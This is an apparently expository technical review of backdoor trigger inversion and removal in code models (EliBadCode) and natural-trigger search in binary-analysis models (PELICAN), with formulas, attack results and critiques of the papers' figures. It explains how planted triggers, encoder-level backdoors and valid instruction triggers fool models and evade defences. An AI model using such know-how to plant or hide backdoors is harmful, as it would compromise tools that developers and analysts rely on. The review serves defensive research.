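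In the published algorithm, the candidates in step 4 do not include the current trigger, so if all 64 swaps increase the loss, the search still moves to the least bad one. This can help it escape a dead end, but the algorithm returns the trigger from the last iteration, which may not be the best one it has tested. Recording the best trigger would add almost no overhead.

Changing one token at a time works only if part of a trigger has some effect on the model. If the model reacted to `testo_init` only when every piece was present, a single correct token would not lower the loss, and the search would have no basis for keeping it. Li and colleagues found with CodeDetector that models trained on whole names often respond to parts of them, so GCG can move towards the trigger in steps.

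### Dropping tokens that do nothing

The search always returns five tokens, even if the backdoor responds to fewer. In Sun and colleagues' example, it returned `Test`, `o`, `Info`, `Create` and `Float`, but only `Test` and `o` had much effect on the loss.

Trigger anchoring removes each token in turn from the full sequence and measures the loss again. It keeps token $t_i$ only if

$$\big|\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t,y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t\setminus t_i,\,y)\big|>0.15,$$

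where $t\setminus t_i$ is the trigger without that token. For a single function, a rise of 0.15 in the loss corresponds to a fall in the probability of the target label from 95% to about 82%.

In the example, anchoring leaves `Testo`, which is six edits from `testo_init`. One edit changes the capital letter and five add the missing `_init`. The complete string, `TestoInfoCreateFloat`, is 15 edits away. The table above also gives 15, but another table in both versions of the paper gives 16. On clone detection, anchoring reduced the distance from 14 to 5.

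EliBadCode therefore recovered only the first half of the planted name. Retraining on that half still almost eliminated the effect of the full trigger, which suggests that the model relied mainly on `testo`. A defender searching a code base for the attacker's samples would know only half of the name.

Anchoring matters more for preserving the model's accuracy than for removing the backdoor. The superfluous tokens `Info`, `Create` and `Float` are common in ordinary names, and retraining on a trigger that contains them can distort how the model treats harmless code. Without anchoring, accuracy after retraining was 60.98% on the whole test set and 54.92% on functions that contained these tokens. The ASR was lower without anchoring, at 0.08% instead of 0.24%, but in a test set of 2,732 functions that is a difference of at most four functions.

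Sun and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.15 after examining backdoored models whose triggers they knew. In CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, removing an effective token changed the loss far more than removing a superfluous one. A defender with an unfamiliar model doesn't know its trigger, so they can't check in this way whether 0.15 is still a good threshold.

The procedure can also wrongly discard trigger tokens that have the same effect. Suppose that `test` and `Test` each activate a backdoor and the inverted trigger contains both. The loss is 0.02 with both tokens, 0.05 with only one and 2.5 with neither. Removing either token alone raises the loss by only 0.03, so anchoring drops both and loses the trigger. Removing tokens one at a time, without restoring them, would prevent this, because once `test` is gone, removing `Test` raises the loss by 2.45.

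### Turning the tokens into a name

The search inserts the embeddings of its five tokens directly into the model's input, but an attacker or a programmer can insert only text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, if the search returns `gets` and `ize`, they form the identifier `getsize`, which the tokenizer might split into `get` and `size`. The model would then receive two tokens that the search had never tested together.

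The published algorithm has no step that joins the tokens, retokenizes the string and checks the result. Sun and colleagues don't report how often a trigger would pass such a check. The capital letters in `TestoInfoCreateFloat` probably help the tokenizer recover the original tokens, since vocabulary entries rarely span a change from lower to upper case. `Testo` has no such change, and whether it splits back into `Test` and `o` depends on the tokenizer's rules.

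A later example shows that a trigger can survive the change. Chen and colleagues ran EliBadCode's search on a CodeBERT model trained on clean data and wrote the five resulting tokens as `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. The underscores were not among the five tokens, so the model received a different sequence from the one in the search. It nevertheless changed its prediction for a defective function to "non-defective". (The new name replaces a field of a structure declared elsewhere, so the altered function is spelled legally but would not compile.)

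Differences in splitting seem to do little harm when the goal is to repair the model, since ASR is low after retraining. They matter more if a defender claims that an attacker could use the inverted trigger as a name. To support that claim, the defender would have to measure the loss again on the finished text. EliBadCode could do this for every candidate during the search, since the tokenizer takes very little time to run compared with the model.

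### Searching for the target word too

In code search, EliBadCode looks for the trigger and the target word together. It starts with random tokens for both, inserts the word into the queries and the trigger into the matching code, computes gradients for each, and then swaps tokens as before. This joint search avoids the separate search for every possible target word that made DBS impractical.

Chen and colleagues, who later used the search with target words they had chosen themselves, define the loss as the squared difference between the model's matching score and a perfect score of 1. With an unknown target word $w$, the same loss would be

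$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)\sim D'}\Big[\big(1-f_{\theta^*}(q\oplus w,\;c\oplus t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $q$ is a query and $c$ a code snippet. A pair of word and trigger that raises the matching score from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.49 to 0.01.

A word and an identifier may also match because they have related meanings. Chen and colleagues renamed the variable `path` to `filename` in a snippet with a hard-coded secret. For the query "Read credentials from file", a CodeBERT model without a planted backdoor then ranked the snippet second instead of sixth. A joint search could return an ordinary pair such as `file` and `filename` instead of the planted pair `file` and `rb`.

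In classification, the defender can compare the loss for one label with the losses for the others, but a joint search returns a single best pair and offers no such comparison. Sun and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether that pair comes from a backdoor or from the normal meaning of the words. They report that 100 iterations were enough to invert the trigger in all 27 attack scenarios, nine of which involve code search, but they don't list the target words that the search returned.

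### How much data and time the search needs

For code search, EliBadCode uses 30 query-code pairs instead of 30 samples per class. With fewer than 20 pairs, it could not find the correct trigger. This would be expected if adversarial perturbations are the main obstacle, because a sequence is more likely to fool the model by chance on ten functions than on 30. Results kept improving up to 30 pairs, the most the team's server could handle, so more might have helped.

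The number of iterations mattered most for CodeT5. With 50 iterations, the search failed in some scenarios, including CodePoisoner on defect detection. Sun and colleagues chose 100 because 150 did not make the search succeed in any more scenarios.

Trigger inversion took about 23 to 53 minutes on a server with two 32 GB Tesla V100 graphics cards. For CodeT5 with the `testo_init` backdoor, it took 26 minutes on defect detection and 53 minutes on clone detection, where each input contains two pieces of code. Most of the work is testing candidate triggers. Evaluating 64 triggers on 30 functions for 100 iterations requires 192,000 predictions per label.

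DBS is considerably faster, but a defender needs to run EliBadCode's search only once per downloaded model, and an hour is short compared with the time it takes to train one. Because the search needs gradients, it cannot run on a model available only through an online service. Sun and colleagues suggest training a copy on the service's outputs and searching that instead, but they did not test this.

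### Deciding between two labels

After EliBadCode searches for a trigger for each label, Sun and colleagues use the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to decide whether the model has a backdoor and which label is the target. If the test flags a label, they treat the model as backdoored. Otherwise, they treat it as clean.

But that test cannot flag a backdoor in a model with two labels, such as a defect detector or clone detector, because both labels always have an anomaly index of about 0.67, well below the threshold of 2. Losses of 0.01 and 2.51, which strongly suggest a backdoor, produce the same index as losses of 1.2 and 1.3.

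A related problem is that the paper's threat model assumes the attacker leaves most labels uninfected. If the attacker targets one of two labels, half are infected.

Sun and colleagues later retrained backdoored models with two labels, so they must have used some other rule or supplied the target label themselves. The paper gives only one other criterion, that the loss for the target label should be far below the loss for any other label, and it does not define "far below". Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for the actual rule in the team's released code.

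This gap also makes EliBadCode's false positive rate of 0% on 24 models hard to interpret. These were probably all two-label models, since DBS also ran on them and cannot handle code search. Sun and colleagues write that EliBadCode can distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, but they don't state how many of the 18 backdoored models it detected, and a test that never flags anything would also have a false positive rate of 0%. Even if the rule works, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to about 46%, because only six models were clean.

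Choosing the label with the lower loss would produce an answer for every model, including clean ones. The two labels are not equally easy to reach even without a backdoor. When Chen and colleagues applied the search to a clean CodeBERT defect detector, the best trigger they found changed 57% of predictions from "defective" to "non-defective", and the best trigger in the other direction changed 18%. The figures were 74% and 62% for UniXcoder, and 10% and 3% for CodeT5.

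"Non-defective" was the easier label to reach in all three models, and it was also the target label in all of EliBadCode's defect detection experiments. Choosing the label with the lower loss might therefore have identified the target correctly even when the search had found an ordinary weakness of the model instead of the planted trigger. Repeating the experiments with "defective" as the target would distinguish between the two explanations.

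A defender could instead judge each label on its own, as Xiang and colleagues did for images, by measuring the share of predictions the inverted trigger changes. A threshold of 50% would be too low here, because the clean CodeBERT and UniXcoder models would both exceed it. Planted triggers from CodePoisoner and BadCode have an ASR of at least 98%, so a threshold between 74% and 98% would seem to work if inverted triggers were as effective as planted ones. Inverted triggers may be less effective, though, and they are all a defender can measure. The paper's tables give the ASR only for planted triggers, so a defender can't use them to set the threshold.

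For a defender who only wants a safe model, a false alarm does as little harm as it did with DBS. When Sun and colleagues retrained clean defect detectors on EliBadCode's triggers, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. With two labels, the defender could skip deciding whether the model has a backdoor and retrain it on both inverted triggers. That could remove a backdoor if there is one, but the defender would not learn whether anybody had tampered with the model.

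## EliBadCode: removing the backdoor with the recovered trigger

Once EliBadCode has a trigger such as `Testo` and a likely target label, it inserts the trigger into some clean functions and fine-tunes the model until the trigger no longer produces that label. Sun and colleagues call this step trigger unlearning. For CodeT5 with the `testo_init` backdoor, unlearning took about one minute on defect detection and eight on clone detection, far less than the trigger search. On code search it took 30 minutes, slightly longer than the trigger search.

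### The unlearning loss

Unlearning uses the attacker's training loss but reverses the sign of the term for triggered code. If $\hat t$ is the inverted trigger, $\hat y$ the suspected target label and $\theta_l$ the parameters of the model's last layer, Sun and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta_l}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta_l),\,y\big)-\ell\big(f(x\oplus\hat t;\theta_l),\,\hat y\big)\Big].$$

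The first term preserves the model's answers on clean code. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the model to make the target label less likely when the trigger is present.

A defender could also use ordinary fine-tuning. They would insert the trigger into clean functions, keep each function's correct label $y$, and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta_l),\,y\big)+\ell\big(f(x\oplus\hat t;\theta_l),\,y\big)\Big].$$

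Neural Cleanse repairs image classifiers in this way, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) and *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) describe.

For a defective function containing the trigger, both losses push the model away from "non-defective", but with different strengths. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the target label, and $z$ its log-odds, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reversed loss is $\log p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $1-p$. The ordinary loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope is $p$. In a freshly backdoored model $p$ might be 0.99, which gives slopes of 0.01 for the reversed loss and 0.99 for the ordinary loss. Once the trigger has stopped working and $p$ is 0.01, the slopes are 0.99 and 0.01.

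So the reversed loss changes the model only slightly while the backdoor is strong, and most after the backdoor is gone. It also has no lower limit, since $\log p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero. A defender who uses it therefore has to decide when to stop, whereas ordinary fine-tuning slows down by itself.

The two losses also treat non-defective functions differently. With correct labels, a non-defective function that contains the trigger stays labelled non-defective, so the model learns that the trigger carries no information. The reversed loss pushes every triggered function towards "defective". If training goes on long enough, the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect, which creates a new backdoor that causes false alarms. False alarms are less dangerous than missed flaws, but they could affect harmless code if the inverted trigger includes common tokens such as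 `Info`.

*Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence that raising the loss is risky for code models. Its method, Lya, raises the loss on poisoned data and adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the model's original task. Lya lowered the attack success rate, but CodeBERT's performance fell significantly. BERT, a similar model for ordinary text, kept more of its performance. The paper suggests that code's stricter rules and CodeBERT's smaller, less varied pre-training data may explain the difference.

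### Which labels the triggered functions had

It is unclear which of the two losses the EliBadCode experiments used. In the introduction and method section of the 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues write that they give the triggered functions the target label, which fits the reversed loss. But in describing the experiments, they write that they give these functions the correct labels, which fits ordinary fine-tuning.

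Only the printed formula or fine-tuning with correct labels could explain the results. Minimizing the ordinary loss with the target label would strengthen the backdoor, and raising the loss on correct labels would teach the model wrong answers.

The statement about correct labels comes from the section on what the team ran, and it matches Neural Cleanse, which the paper cites for this step. The paper also mentions no stopping rule, which the reversed loss would need.

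Two results fit the reversed loss better. The first is how completely the attack disappeared. After unlearning, the `testo_init` trigger had an ASR of 0.24% on CodeBERT and 0.15% on CodeT5, or at most six and four functions in a test set of 2,732. These models are right only about 63% of the time, so many of their predictions are probably borderline. Almost any new name would likely flip a few of them, even if the model had learned to treat the trigger as neutral.

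The other result is the low accuracy of 54.92% on functions containing superfluous trigger tokens when EliBadCode skipped trigger anchoring. Fine-tuning with correct labels should teach the model to ignore these tokens. The reversed loss would instead push functions containing them towards "defective", which would lower accuracy.

The reversed loss therefore seems somewhat more likely, but the published text doesn't settle this. The team's released code should show which labels they used. A defender could also test a repaired model by adding the trigger to functions it labels non-defective and counting how many become defective. ASR doesn't include these flips because it only counts flips towards the target label, so a reversed backdoor scores as well as a removed one.

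### Changing only the last layer

Most of a code model is an encoder, a stack of layers that turns code into a list of numbers called a representation. In a classifier, a small last layer converts this representation into labels. EliBadCode fine-tunes only that last layer, because fine-tuning the whole model on a small data set can make it lose much of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Sun and colleagues tried both approaches on a backdoored defect detector, fine-tuning the last layer alone removed the backdoor without harming accuracy.

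CodeBERT has about 125 million parameters and represents a function with 768 numbers. A single linear last layer from these numbers to two labels has only 1,538 parameters, so a few thousand examples are a lot of training data for it.

A toy model shows how so small a change can disable a backdoor. Suppose the representation has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, measures the evidence for a defect, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 if the encoder has detected the trigger and 0 otherwise. The last layer computes

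$$s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2$$

and labels the function defective if $s$ is positive. In the backdoored model, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-10$. A defective function with $h_1=2$ has a score of 2, but adding the trigger lowers the score to −8 and changes the label. If unlearning sets $w_2$ to 0, the score is 2 with or without the trigger. Clean functions have $h_2=0$, so the change doesn't affect them at all.

In the toy model, clean functions also place no limit on $w_2$. The reversed loss would keep raising $w_2$ past zero, and at $w_2=5$ the trigger would make the model classify a harmless function with $h_1=-2$ as defective.

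The toy model also suggests why `Testo` was enough to repair a model backdoored with `testo_init`. Unlearning only requires both names to activate the same feature in the representation. If the search returns an adversarial perturbation that works through another feature, unlearning will disable that feature and leave $w_2$ unchanged. This may have happened when Sun and colleagues skipped the vocabulary filter, since the planted trigger's ASR was still 100% after retraining.

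A sharp fall in the planted trigger's ASR is therefore good evidence that the inverted trigger uses the same mechanism. But only researchers who planted the backdoor can measure that fall. An ordinary defender can confirm that the inverted trigger no longer works, but this is weak evidence that a different trigger they failed to find has also stopped working. They could learn more by running the search again on the repaired model. If it quickly finds another effective trigger for the same label, the first repair was probably incomplete. Sun and colleagues don't report a second search.

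### How much clean data the repair needs

Searching for a trigger in a defect detector requires only 60 clean functions, but unlearning requires far more. Sun and colleagues use clean data equal to 10% of the training set, which is about 2,185 functions for Devign and 9,010 pairs for the usual subset of BigCloneBench. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the defender has only a few clean samples. A company with a public benchmark or its own labelled code could meet the requirement, but somebody with 60 functions could only run the search, not repair the model as the paper describes.

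EliBadCode inserts the trigger into 20% of these clean samples. Sun and colleagues varied the share and found that a small one was enough to remove the backdoor, while a large one lowered accuracy. This fits the toy model, where triggered functions also contain real evidence for or against a defect, so training on them can change $w_1$ as well as $w_2$. The other 80% of the samples help keep $w_1$ where it was. With the reversed loss, a larger share would also push more functions towards "defective", which might bias the last layer towards that label for all code.

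Sun and colleagues report that 20% of the clean samples for the CodeBERT defect detector is about 218 functions, but 20% of the 2,185 clean samples is 437. A count of 218 would be consistent with clean data making up 5% of the training set instead of 10%. With 437, the defender would insert the trigger into as many functions as the attacker poisoned, since 20% of 10% is also 2% of the training set.

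### Results in 27 scenarios

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on every combination of three attacks (CodePoisoner, BadCode and AFRAIDOOR), three tasks and three models. They compared it with DBS and with two defences designed for text models, ONION and AttDef. ONION removes tokens that a separate language model, here CodeLlama-7B, rates as unlikely in their context, on the assumption that an inserted trigger looks out of place. AttDef uses a language model to detect inputs that look poisoned. In those inputs, it masks the tokens that contribute most to the prediction before the suspect model gives its answer.

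The table shows the range across the three models for CodePoisoner and BadCode. A successful defence has a low ASR and a high ANR.

| Attack and task | Measure | No defence | ONION | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner, defect detection | ASR | 98.48–100% | 86.43–90.00% | 0.15–2.39% |
| CodePoisoner, clone detection | ASR | 100% | 76.98–79.09% | 3.16–5.86% |
| CodePoisoner, code search | ANR | 9.11–10.04% | 18.25–21.56% | 24.76–25.12% |
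| BadCode, defect detection | ASR | 99.52–99.92% | 88.61–90.36% | 1.95–3.27% |
| BadCode, clone detection | ASR | 100% | 77.65–79.03% | 5.00–8.13% |
| BadCode, code search | ANR | 9.17–10.56% | 19.78–21.90% | 24.77–25.69% |

AFRAIDOOR was harder to remove, with an ASR of about 10 to 16% after unlearning.

ONION probably did poorly because unusual names are common in code. A rare word stands out in an English sentence, but `testo_init` is not much stranger than many real function names.

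AttDef was more effective in some scenarios but reduced accuracy more. On defect detection with CodePoisoner, it reduced the ASR to about 18% for CodeBERT and 19% for CodeT5, but accuracy fell by 5.5 and 7.7 percentage points. The tokens that contribute most to a prediction often include the real evidence for a defect, so masking them can remove information the model needs. On clone detection, the ASR stayed above 60%.

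Both defences work on individual inputs and leave the backdoor in place, so the user has to keep running them as long as the model is in use. EliBadCode repairs the model once, and the model then runs as fast as before.

Extra training alone can't explain why the attacks stopped working, since the ASR stayed above 92% in the control experiment, which used clean code without the inverted trigger.

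Sun and colleagues also ran a significance test comparing EliBadCode with DBS in 18 scenarios and report p-values below 0.0001 in all of them. They don't state how many ASR measurements went into each comparison. The test they used, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, needs about nine runs of each method to produce a p-value that small, even if every EliBadCode result beats every DBS result. The differences on CodePoisoner are so large that a test is hardly necessary, but the p-values add little without the number of runs.

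### What the repair costs in accuracy

According to the paper's abstract, EliBadCode reduced BadCode's average ASR on defect detection from 99.76% to 2.64%, with an average accuracy loss of 0.01%. The per-model results show a larger average loss of 1.2 percentage points, or about 32 of the 2,732 test functions. Accuracy fell from 62.88% to 61.86% for CodeBERT, from 63.72% to 62.91% for CodeT5 and from 64.71% to 62.98% for UniXcoder.

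The 2024 version of the paper suggests where the error came from. It lists an average accuracy of 62.89% for both DBS and EliBadCode. That is correct for DBS, but EliBadCode's three results average 62.58%, so Sun and colleagues may have copied the DBS figure by mistake. The average before the repair was 63.77%, which is 0.88 points higher than 62.89%. As a fraction, this difference is 0.0088, which rounds to 0.01, and someone may then have added a percent sign. A copied DBS figure would also explain why the abstract describes the loss as the same as the baseline's.

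Performance on clone detection seems to improve. For CodePoisoner, F1 rose from between 93% and 95% to between 96% and 97%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the additional training, and their control experiment supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on clean code alone gave F1 scores of 96.56%, 96.24% and 97.34%, while EliBadCode gave 96.53%, 96.21% and 97.37%. Unlearning the trigger therefore made almost no difference to F1.

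Since extra training can improve a model, the control is also a better baseline for defect detection than the model before the repair. Compared with the control, unlearning lowered accuracy by about 0.9 to 1 points for CodePoisoner and 1.1 to 2.2 points for BadCode, which is still a modest loss for removing a backdoor.

### How complete the repair is in code search

In code search, unlearning raised the ANR from about 10% to about 25%. In a list of 100 snippets, this would move the triggered snippet from about 10th place to about 25th, below the ten results that search tools usually show. Sun and colleagues regard this as a partial repair because they take 50% as the snippet's original position.

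The results are surprisingly uniform for a partial repair. Across three attacks and three models, all nine values lie between 24.20% and 25.69%, although the same attacks retained considerably different amounts of ASR on the classification tasks. The team says it attacks snippets initially ranked in the top 50% of the list, which may explain the uniformity. If that means snippets from anywhere in the top half, their average starting position would be about 25%, and EliBadCode would have removed the backdoor's effect completely.

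But the discussion of the results clearly treats the middle of the list as the starting point, as it was in the original BadCode experiments. When Chen and colleagues later used unlearning against triggers they had found in clean search models, the ANR rose to 47–50%. Reporting the ANR of the same snippets without a trigger would show whether 25% is a full or partial recovery.

If the recovery is partial, one reason may be that EliBadCode changes only the last layer. Sun and colleagues justify this by noting that the last layer is usually a classifier. A search model that compares the vectors of queries and snippets may have no classifier at the end, and they don't specify which parameters they changed in that case.

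Fine-tuning on clean code alone, without the inverted trigger, raised the ANR to between 15% and 16%, accounting for 34 to 44% of the total gain for CodePoisoner and BadCode. Such fine-tuning seems to weaken a backdoor more in code search than in classification, where it barely changed the ASR.

### A larger model and an input filter

Sun and colleagues also planted CodePoisoner's backdoor in StarCoderBase-1B, a code model with about one billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as CodeBERT. After unlearning, the ASR was 2.87% on defect detection and 5.17% on clone detection, compared with 53.05% and 60.43% for ONION. In code search, the ANR rose from 10.23% to 26.36%. The trigger search and unlearning evidently still worked at this size, but the model is small by 2026 standards, and the team used it for the same three tasks, not for writing code.

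The EliBadCode paper suggests, but does not test, unlearning with LoRA for larger models. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices inside the network. Unlike changes to the last layer, these matrices can alter how the encoder processes the trigger.

The inverted trigger can also serve as a filter, without unlearning. Sun and colleagues combine this filter with ONION and AttDef. The defender compares the vector of each token in an incoming function with the vectors of the inverted trigger's tokens, and removes the token if the similarity is above 0.9. The ASR fell to 0% for the two attacks they tried.

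The filter suits a defender with little clean data, since it needs the 30 samples per class for the search but not the additional 10% of the training set. It compares vectors instead of exact text, which may also help it catch `test` when the search returns `Test`.

Sun and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the filter. Tokens such as `Test` and `o` are common in harmless code, so removing them everywhere could damage many clean functions, much as AttDef did. Measuring accuracy separately on clean functions that contain tokens similar to the trigger would show how serious the problem is. The filter also leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is still exposed.

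### Backdoors inherited from the encoder

Changing the last layer stops the model from acting on the trigger, but the encoder can still detect it. Chen and colleagues measured how far a planted trigger shifts the representation of code in each layer of a 12-layer model. The average shift was below 1.1 in the first seven layers, jumped to 6.66 in the eighth and reached 7.82 in the twelfth. Much of the backdoor's effect therefore arises well before the last layer. In the toy model, $h_2$ is still 1 when the trigger is present, even though $w_2$ is now 0.

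This is harmless as long as the repaired last layer stays in place. But developers often reuse an encoder for a new task by replacing its last layer with an untrained one and fine-tuning the model on new data. Doing this to a model that EliBadCode has repaired discards the repair.

In the toy model, the new last layer starts with a random value for $w_2$. The gradient for that weight is proportional to $h_2$, which is 0 for every clean function, so training on clean data never changes it. If the weight is large, the old trigger will also affect the new task. The attacker could not choose the direction of the effect, but could discover it by testing the finished model. Full fine-tuning would also change the encoder, but nothing in clean data specifically trains it to stop recognizing the trigger.

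An attacker can also plant the backdoor in the encoder before anyone fine-tunes it. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) describes an attacker who plants backdoors during pre-training and uploads the model to a public site. The backdoors survive when users fine-tune the model on clean data for their own tasks. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) describes how image and text models inherit backdoors in a similar way.

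*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (ICSE 2026) describes a more recent attack on code encoders. The attacker releases a poisoned encoder, and the victim fine-tunes it entirely on clean data, so filtering that data can't help. In tests with three pre-trained models and three software engineering tasks, the average ASR was 91.62%, while normal performance fell by only 1.26%. Several popular defences that inspect inputs also failed to flag those containing the trigger.

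There are no published results for EliBadCode against this attack, and Sun and colleagues planted all their backdoors during fine-tuning. In principle, a defender could fine-tune the poisoned encoder for defect detection, search the finished model for a trigger, and then unlearn it in the last layer. This could work if the trigger is an identifier and the search finds it, because the method doesn't require the backdoor to have come from the fine-tuning data. But the repair would protect only that defect detector. Anyone who used the same encoder for clone detection would have to repeat the process, and a search on the encoder alone would need a different loss because an encoder doesn't output labels.

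A more lasting repair would have to change the encoder itself. A defender could add a penalty such as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(x\oplus\hat t)-h(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the representation, so that the encoder learns to represent a function in the same way with and without the inverted trigger. A new last layer would then have nothing to respond to. This would mean updating millions of parameters instead of a few thousand, which brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting that led Sun and colleagues to leave the encoder alone. The losses CodeBERT suffered with Lya, despite a penalty designed to protect its original abilities, suggest that the risk is real.

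## PELICAN: triggers that must be valid machine instructions

EliBadCode can build a trigger token by token because almost any string of letters, digits and underscores is a valid name. Compiled programs, however, consist of machine instructions, each of which must have a particular form. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran into this constraint in *PELICAN* when they searched for triggers in models that analyse compiled programs. Security analysts use such models to study malware and other software whose source code they don't have.

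Zhang and colleagues searched unpoisoned models for natural triggers, which are patterns that act like a planted trigger even though the model was trained on clean data. They also took the attacker's perspective, so a trigger was useful only if the program containing it still ran.

One of the models, StateFormer, predicts how many parameters a function has and what types they are. It splits each instruction into tokens, so that `movsxd rax, esi` becomes four tokens, and replaces every number with the token `NUM`. The team first tried GBDA, a method for attacking text models that mixes tokens much as DBS does. It returned this sequence:

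`MOV MOV MOV [ [ [ RDX RDX RDX RDX`

Placing the sequence at the start of a function changed StateFormer's prediction for more than 90% of functions. In both of the paper's examples, the model predicted a third parameter, a pointer, that the function doesn't have.

The sequence GBDA found is not valid code, because `MOV` copies a value and needs both a destination and a source, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. No attacker could use the sequence in this form, but it exploits a real weakness in StateFormer. `RDX` is a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, and in the programs studied it holds a function's third argument. A `MOV` with brackets reads or writes memory at some address. Zhang and colleagues conclude that StateFormer probably takes this combination as a sign that the third argument is a pointer, regardless of how the code uses it.

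### Searching whole instructions

PELICAN searches a dictionary of whole instructions instead of single tokens. The dictionary contains 119,640 different instructions, with numbers replaced by `NUM`, collected from the SPEC2000 benchmark suite compiled with many different settings. Every entry is valid by itself, so any sequence of entries follows the syntax of machine code. This works because most of that syntax applies within a single instruction, which has nine tokens on average and 17 at most. In Java, by contrast, a closing brace may be hundreds of lines from the opening one.

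PICCOLO mixed whole words for a similar reason. Its word list would miss identifiers that programmers make up, but they can't make up machine instructions, so a dictionary of instructions taken from real programs covers much more of what an attacker could use.

Trying every entry is feasible for a trigger of one instruction. Testing each on 30 functions takes about 3.6 million predictions, or an hour at a thousand per second. For three instructions, the number of combinations is

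$$119{,}640^3\approx 1.7\times 10^{15}.$$

At a million predictions per second, testing each combination on just one function would take 54 years.

PELICAN therefore mixes instructions in the way DBS mixes tokens. (Seven of its nine authors had also worked on DBS.) The embedding $d(i)$ of instruction $i$ is a table with 17 rows, one for each token position, and 768 columns. Each position in the trigger holds a weighted average of all these tables:

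$$t=\sum_{i=1}^{119{,}640}\gamma_i\,d(i).$$

As in DBS, the softmax turns adjustable weights $p_i$ into the shares $\gamma_i$. The search changes these weights to raise the average loss for the correct answer, so any wrong answer counts as a success. DBS and EliBadCode instead lower the loss for one target label.

If $G$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the mixture $t$, then each instruction has a score $g_i$, the sum of the products of matching entries in $G$ and $d(i)$. The gradient for its weight is

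$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=\gamma_i\Big(g_i-\sum_j\gamma_j g_j\Big).$$

An instruction gains weight if its score is above the weighted average. Suppose three instructions have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and scores of 4, 1 and −2. The average is 1.9, so the first gains weight and the other two lose it. A single gradient computation scores all 119,640 instructions in the dictionary, but the dictionary takes up about 6 GB of graphics memory.

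The mixture is not valid code. If `push rbp` and `mov rbp, rsp` each have half the weight, the first row is half `PUSH` and half `MOV`. The trigger becomes a real instruction only when one entry has all the weight. The published formula, unlike the one in DBS, has no temperature to force this. Since the weights don't always settle on one entry, PELICAN keeps the five instructions with the most weight as candidates and adds variants of them, such as ones with a different register.

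A valid instruction can still break a program by overwriting a value the program needs later. PELICAN therefore adjusts the code around the trigger so that registers and memory end up with the same contents as before, then checks that the two versions are equivalent. The evaluation covered 1,800 modified programs. When the source code was available, every program passed its benchmark tests. When only the compiled program was available, 93.3% passed, and the failures came from errors in converting the program back into instructions. With three trigger instructions, the programs ran about 8% slower on average.

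These adjustments also favour triggers that work on many functions. In one example, an instruction optimized for a single function fooled the model when the team inserted it without other changes, but it stopped working once they adjusted the surrounding code.

Searching for a trigger took about 30 minutes per model, using roughly 2,000 functions.

### Results on 15 models

Zhang and colleagues tested PELICAN on 15 models for five tasks: finding functions and instructions in raw bytes, recovering function signatures, predicting function names, identifying compiler settings and matching similar functions. They counted an attack as successful if the model was right about a function before the change and wrong afterwards. This is easier than making the model give a chosen label, which is what attack success rate (ASR) measures for the planted backdoors in earlier sections.

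With three instructions, the average ASR was 86.09% according to the paper's introduction, although the results for the individual models average 86.49%. The ASR was 63.87% with one instruction and 95.00% with seven.

Three of the models read raw bytes, so their triggers were bytes that did not have to be instructions from the dictionary or part of the running program. These models were the easiest to attack, with an ASR of 96% to 100%. The other 12 models, which have an average ASR of 83.6%, are a better test of the instruction search.

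Making a model give one chosen answer required longer triggers. PELICAN's seven-instruction triggers produced the chosen answer for 86% to 94% of functions, depending on the model. Seven random instructions did so for 0% to 46%, so inserting unusual code does not by itself explain the results.

The team also compared PELICAN with the text method on seven models, with three instructions each.

| Model | Text method, forced to be valid | PELICAN |
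|---|---|---|
| StateFormer | 50.95% | 77.52% |
| EKLAVYA++ | 31.25% | 89.63% |
| in-nomine++ | 16.69% | 81.52% |
| S2V++ | 19.05% | 73.68% |
| Trex | 59.17% | 89.89% |
| SAFE++ | 67.21% | 94.76% |
| S2V-B++ | 60.10% | 78.68% |

The averages are 43.5% and 83.7%, a gap of about 40 percentage points. The introduction describes PELICAN's ASR as 93.01% higher, which can only be a relative difference.

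Some of that gap comes from how the team made the text method produce valid code. They removed the operations that need the most operands, one after another, until the result was valid. In the worst case, this leaves only instructions with no operands. A less drastic repair might have narrowed the gap.

Results on StateFormer give a rough idea of how much the validity requirement weakens a trigger. The illegal sequence had ten tokens, about as many as one average instruction, and changed more than 90% of predictions. One valid instruction from PELICAN, inserted without changing the program's behaviour, had an ASR of only 45%, and it took seven instructions to reach 95%. An attacker can therefore make up for the constraints with a longer trigger, at least on this model.

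These triggers arise from patterns in the training data. For example, the instruction `mov ebx, edx` makes EKLAVYA, another model that recovers function signatures, classify the third parameter as an integer. A function receives that parameter in `edx`, but any call to another function may overwrite the register, so compilers often copy the parameter to `ebx`, which calls preserve. The instruction is common in functions whose third parameter is an integer and rare elsewhere, so EKLAVYA learned to rely on it.

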